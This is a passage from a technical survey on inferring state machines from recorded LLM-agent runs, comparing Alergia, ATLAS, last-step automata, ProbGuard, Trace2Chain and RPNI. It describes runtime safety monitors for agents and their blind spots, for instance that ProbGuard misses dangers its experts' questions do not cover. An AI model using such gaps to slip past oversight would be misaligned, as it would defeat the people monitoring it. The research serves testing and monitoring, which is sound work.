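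These shares may not apply to agents that communicate over A2A. The recordings come from frameworks whose agents usually share a developer, and from models that are now outdated. The categories can also overlap. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels for one failure because causes often interact. It examines only multi-round conversations that ended with a wrong result, so it does not show how often the same communication problems occur in successful ones.

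Recorded conversations may also lack the information needed to find faults that depend on timing. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) reports finding no instances of one type of concurrency fault in 600 of the runs that Cemri and colleagues collected, which puts the rate below 0.61% with 95% confidence. But the recordings mainly show conversations and tool calls, while the fault concerns data that several agents share. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a cancellation crosses a completion notice between two A2A agents.

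## State machines learned from recorded agent runs

Passive learning infers a state machine from existing recordings of an agent's runs, such as the logs its owner keeps. Unlike an active learner, a passive learner can't choose each query based on earlier replies, so it is limited to whatever the users, tools and other agents happened to do. However, it doesn't need to reset the target or send it any messages. It still needs a mapper to give each recorded message an abstract name.

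### What positive examples leave open

Recordings can show that a sequence of steps is possible, but not that one is impossible. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that no method can identify every finite automaton from positive examples alone, however many it receives.

Suppose some recorded runs of a booking agent contain one search, some two and some three. The learner could add a loop that allows any number of searches, or build a machine that allows at most three. If it adds the loop but the agent actually stops at three, every later recording will still fit the machine, so the recordings will never reveal the mistake. A learner that never adds loops avoids this mistake, but it never finds the right machine for an agent that can search any number of times. Gold showed that every strategy fails for some automaton and some order of examples.

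Real recordings often contain more information than this. If the target is deterministic, a recorded reply rules out all other replies to the same sequence. If it isn't, the learner can count how often each step followed each history. Alergia, which Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994, uses these counts to learn a Markov chain, which gives the probability of each next step.

### Alergia on 100 short runs

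Suppose a booking agent's log contains 100 runs. In 60, the agent searches and then books. In 20, it searches twice and then books. In the other 20, it asks the client a question, searches and gives up.

Alergia first arranges the runs in a tree with one node for each beginning of a run:

| Steps so far | Visits | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| (none) | 100 | search 80, ask 20 |
| search | 80 | book 60, search 20 |
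| search, search | 20 | book 20 |
| ask | 20 | search 20 |
| ask, search | 20 | give up 20 |

It then looks for nodes to merge. In the version for Markov chains with labelled states, two nodes can merge only if they end in the same step and their next steps, and the steps after those, have similar frequencies. The test for similarity is the same as in the version of L* for Markov decision processes.

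The agent books next in 75% of the 80 visits to "search" and in all 20 visits to "search, search". With $\alpha = 0.05$, the test allows a difference of up to 46 percentage points between nodes with these visit counts, so Alergia merges them. The merged state has 100 visits, of which 80 lead to a booking and 20 lead back to the same state.

The node "ask, search" also ends in a search, but the agent always gives up afterwards, which it never does from the merged state. The limit here is 44 points and the difference is 100, so Alergia keeps the nodes apart. Dividing the counts by the visits gives the final chain:

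| State | Next state |
|---|---|
| Start | search A 80%, ask 20% |
| search A | book 80%, search A 20% |
| ask | search B 100% |
| search B | give up 100% |

The two search states could help a developer find a fault, such as an agent that cannot use the client's answer. The loop at search A is a guess. It implies that 4% of the runs that begin with a search contain at least three searches, although no recorded run contained more than two.

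If only two runs had contained the question, the test would have allowed a difference of 110 percentage points, more than any two nodes can differ. Alergia would then have merged all the searches into one state that leads to giving up in 2 of 102 visits. The chain would still contain the failure, but not its connection to the question.

### What ATLAS learned from 20 runs per machine

Lopez-Miguel and colleagues applied Alergia to an agent that tests computer security. The agent ran 20 times on each of 12 deliberately vulnerable virtual machines, with a limit of 20 turns per run.

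Raw commands and outputs vary too much for Alergia to find many similar nodes, so the ATLAS system uses a language model to sort them into categories. The language model proposes categories for the agent's actions and for the observations the machine returns, merges categories with similar meanings, and assigns a pair of categories to each step of each run. These pairs become the state labels.

In the machine that Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe in most detail, every recorded path ended in success, but the agent was often inefficient. After getting the decisive information, the agent used it immediately in 30% of cases and explored further in the other 70%. The machine also showed that the agent often wrote a malformed command after looking up information about users, a pattern that would look like an isolated mistake in a single log.

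Some chains were too large to read easily. To reduce one from 41 states to seven, the researchers kept only the most probable transitions, removed states that could not lead to success, and collapsed each loop into a single state. The two remaining loops, originally 2 and 11 states, consisted mainly of exploration, but a step that was important for success disappeared into one of them. Simplifying a chain this way helps explain how an agent succeeds, but it removes the rare transitions and dead ends that a tester looking for unhandled states would want to see.

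The researchers also tested whether the chains could help two smaller language models on the same machines. Each model had five runs per machine with each kind of hint, or 60 runs in total.

| Hints from the chain | Successes, 8-billion-parameter model | Successes, 14-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 60 | 1 of 60 |
| Most common successful path | 1 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
| Strategy of two or three steps | 5 of 60 | 7 of 60 |
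| Detailed guide | 5 of 60 | 13 of 60 |
| One suggestion per step | 17 of 60 | 23 of 60 |

In the best mode, a program tracked the current state in the chain and suggested one action at a time. All 17 of the smaller model's successes came from four of the 12 machines. The chains clearly contained usable information, but it is unclear how much of the improvement they caused. The best mode also prevented repetition and detected dead ends, and no small model received advice drawn from the raw logs without a chain.

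Twenty independent runs also have a 54% chance of missing something that an agent does in 3% of runs.

### When the last step is the state

*Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler rule, under which all histories that end in the same kind of step lead to the same state. The machine therefore has one state for each kind of step, plus an initial state. Applied to the 100 booking runs, this rule would give a single search state, from which the agent books in 80 of 120 visits, searches again in 20 and gives up in 20. The machine would not show the connection between the question and giving up, even though it occurred 20 times.

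They applied this rule to twelve public datasets of 184 to 8,337 runs each. The tasks included coding, web navigation, desktop and phone use, customer service and delegation between agents. Fixed rules sorted the steps into 6 to 42 kinds, mostly by the tool the agent called or the type of message. The resulting machines had 7 to 43 states and could follow at least 99.7% of the steps in runs that weren't used to build them.

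Whether a machine could follow a run barely predicted whether the run succeeded. Cho and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict failure from other features, including how often a run visited each state, how many errors occurred there and how improbable the run's transitions were. They measured its performance by AUROC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random failed run as more likely to fail than a random successful one. The classifier scored between 0.70 and 0.94 on nine datasets, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

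The highest score was for a set of telecom customer-service tasks. Successful and failed runs of these tasks used the same states and transitions and differed only in how often they used them, so a tester who looked only for unusual transitions would have found nothing.

On one set of coding tasks, successful runs reached 9 states and failed runs reached all 25. But 84% of the runs failed, so the failures would be expected to reach more states. The 16 extra states also came from rare variants in how the system parsed tool output, so they may not represent different situations for the agent.

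Loops were an unreliable sign of failure. Failed runs in this coding dataset returned to an earlier state 54.8 times on average, compared with 25.3 times for successful ones. On web navigation, successful runs looped more than failed ones, 9.9 times compared with 6.4. A monitor that stopped coding runs for looping too much caught 95.5% of the failures, on average about a third of the way through the run. However, 85.9% of the runs it stopped were failures, so it was hardly more selective than stopping every run.

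To help the language model GPT-4.1 mini predict the next step, the researchers gave it a summary of the transitions from the current state. Its predictions were more accurate with this summary than with Agent Workflow Memory, a method that summarises successful runs, on all eight datasets. Accuracy rose from 65.5% to 81.2% on web navigation, but only from 56.5% to 57.3% on airline customer service.

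The best result, 100% on another set of coding tasks, warrants caution because a neural network that could use up to 50 earlier steps scored only 85.8% on that dataset. It is unclear how a summary based on the last step could do so much better. On the telecom tasks, the same kind of network reached 81.2%, while choosing the most common transition in the state machine gave 61.8%, so earlier steps evidently contain information that the last step does not.

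However, Alergia, which keeps more history, produced up to six times as many states from the same data, and with identical features its machines were usually worse at predicting failure. Cho and colleagues attribute the worse predictions to having fewer visits per state, which makes the estimates less reliable.

They also found that one machine built from the runs of four language models could replay all four models' runs perfectly. This is weak evidence that the models behave alike, because the machine was built from runs of all of them. In a better test, machines built from one model's customer-service runs could follow 96% to 99% of the steps in the other models' runs. The available tools and the surrounding software probably determine much of the machines' structure.

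### AgentGuard, ProbGuard and Trace2Chain

Other systems learn probabilities from recordings after someone has defined the states another way. In Roham Koohestani's AgentGuard (2025), people define the states by hand, according to Lopez-Miguel and colleagues.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) defines a state by the answers to yes-or-no questions that experts choose. For a household agent, two questions might be whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen, which give at most four states. A monitor uses the learned chain to estimate the probability that a run will stay safe, and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold. In tests with household agents, one version reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% while retaining 80% of the original task completion. The experts also have to specify which states are unsafe, so the monitor can't detect a danger that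 none of their questions covers.

Trace2Chain, from Tran-Truong and Le's *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026), groups steps with similar features, such as the type of tool, the error code and whether the step was a retry. Each group is a state, and two more states represent success and failure. It then checks whether the current state is enough to predict the next one or the previous state matters too. In tests on seven controlled sets of runs, the predicted share of runs that had succeeded by any given step was within 5.3 percentage points of the share in held-out data. Tests on raw runs from standard agent benchmarks remain future work.

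These definitions affect what happens to a kind of step that appears in only one run:

| System | What defines a state | A kind of step that appears once |
|---|---|---|
| ATLAS | The category of the step and what tends to follow it | Remains as an improbable transition, unless the model puts it in a common category |
| Cho and colleagues | The last kind of step | The transition to it is usually deleted |
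| ProbGuard | The answers to experts' questions | Is visible only if it changes an answer |
| Trace2Chain | A group of similar steps | Joins a group, possibly with more common steps |

ProbGuard and Trace2Chain also give a small probability to transitions that appear in no recorded run, so that they are not treated as impossible. Trace2Chain adds one to every transition count. In a chain with five ordinary states, each unseen transition from a state with ten recorded visits therefore gets a probability of $1/17$, or about 6%. This probability comes from the formula and is not evidence of what the agent would do.

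Unfinished runs are another difficulty. Trace2Chain uses their transitions but counts them as neither successes nor failures. If a client never answers an agent's question and the task waits forever, the log may contain an unfinished run. The chain would include the steps that led to the question, but the estimated failure rate might not reflect the problem.

### Do the same runs give the same categories?

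Cho and colleagues used fixed rules, which always turn the same recordings into the same symbols and therefore the same machine. ATLAS relies on a language model, which may produce different categories if it processes the same recordings again. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues describe the ATLAS alphabet as stable, but they report no test in which the model labelled the same runs twice.

If the model labeled the same kind of message "ask" in one run and "report" in another, Alergia would build the difference into the chain as if the agent had behaved differently. Comparing two versions of an agent would also be difficult, because a change in the chain could come from the agent or from the labels. Reusing the categories from the first analysis for later runs would help, although the model could still label individual steps inconsistently.

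The transfer experiment is indirect evidence that the categories were good enough for some purposes. In the best mode, the small model had to assign each new step to an existing category so that the program could follow the chain, and runs in this mode succeeded on several machines. The experiment does not show that a second labelling would give the same chain.

Cho and colleagues tested how much the level of detail matters by comparing their usual categories with a much coarser set that recorded little more than who sent each message. The machines could follow at least 99.9% of steps at every level of detail, but this is a weak test because a machine with only two or three kinds of step can follow almost any conversation. The finer categories predicted failure at least as well as the coarse ones on ten of the twelve datasets. The difference was largest where the coarse set had at most three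 categories. On those datasets, the finer categories raised the AUROC by 0.05 to 0.20.

Even consistent categories can hide the relevant difference, because the problem of fitting free text into a small alphabet applies to recordings too.

### Situations that no run entered

In the open/send service, a repeated "open" eventually closes the session without warning, and recordings can miss this. Suppose the service's log contains two runs by ordinary clients. In one, the client sends "open", "send", "send" and receives "ok", "ack", "ack". In the other, the client sends "send", "open", "send" and receives "error", "ok", "ack".

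RPNI, a state-merging algorithm for deterministic systems, merges nodes unless their recorded outputs contradict each other. From these two runs, it would learn the following machine:

| State | open | send |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | ok, go to 1 | error, stay in 0 |
| 1 | not recorded | ack, stay in 1 |

Unlike an actively learned state machine, one learned passively from recorded runs can have empty cells in its transition table. An empty cell means only that no recorded client sent that input in that state. The service might handle the input correctly or incorrectly.

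One reply is that recordings from deployment cover the situations that matter most, because they show what real clients do. If no client sends a second "open", the fault harms nobody. Deployment also produces events that an outside tester would struggle to cause, such as a failing tool or two messages that cross. If a service handles 10,000 requests a day and a particular crossing occurs once in 100,000 requests, a month of logs will contain about three examples. A tester would need about 300,000 independent runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once.

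This argument works well for finding faults that already affect users, but it is weaker for security, because attackers look for sequences that ordinary clients never send. An ordinary TLS client that sends a certificate also proves that it holds the matching key, so normal traffic would not have shown that Java's library accepted clients without this proof. The argument is also weaker when clients change. A new partner's agent may send valid messages in an order that no previous agent used, and earlier logs won't show how the service responds.

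*Uses of Active and Passive Learning in Stateful Fuzzing* (2024) suggests giving a passive learner runs produced by a fuzzer, so the recordings don't have to come from normal use. This can be much faster than active learning, and the runs can include malformed messages, but the result depends on how well the fuzzer explores the target.

### Active and passive learning on the same protocols

*Active vs. Passive* (Aichernig, Muškardin and Pferscher, 2022) compared active and passive learning on network protocols. The targets were existing Mealy machines of seven Bluetooth devices and five servers for MQTT, a protocol that passes messages between small devices. The machines had 3 to 18 states, and L* learned all of them correctly.

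The researchers then gave RPNI as many random input sequences as L* had used in total, including its conformance tests, along with the targets' replies. RPNI found the correct machine in 11 of 35 attempts on the Bluetooth devices and none of 25 on the MQTT servers. With twice as many sequences, it succeeded in 19 of the 35 Bluetooth attempts and still in none of the MQTT attempts.

The wrong machines still gave the right outputs on more than 99.7% of the test sequences. This accuracy does not rule out a rare fault, because the remaining sequences may be the ones that expose it.

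Missing data also made some machines too large. For one MQTT server with 17 states, RPNI learned machines with 64.4 states on average, apparently because it lacked enough observations to merge nodes. A tester who treated every extra state as suspicious would have had dozens of false leads.

However, passive learning did not always need more data. When the researchers removed redundant sequences from the data that L* had collected, RPNI learned every machine correctly from about a quarter of the original number, so the choice of sequences mattered more than the quantity. But the researchers used the known target machine to decide which sequences to keep, and a tester with a black box has no such machine to consult.

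The random sequences were probably better for this purpose than ordinary logs. Aichernig and colleagues chose them because they expected real logs to be incomplete. A Bluetooth log, for example, would probably omit optional requests that a device does not need to connect. But their targets were deterministic and easy to reset, which suits L*. L* would lose some of that advantage with an agent that varies its replies and remembers earlier clients, and the comparison did not test such an agent.

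The two methods can also work together. Aichernig and colleagues cite a 2009 proposal by Neil Walkinshaw, John Derrick and Qiang Guo, in which a passive learner builds the hypothesis and active tests check it. For the open/send service, the tester would see the empty cell and try a second "open". That test would return an ordinary error, and the tester would still need to send two more messages to find the fault.
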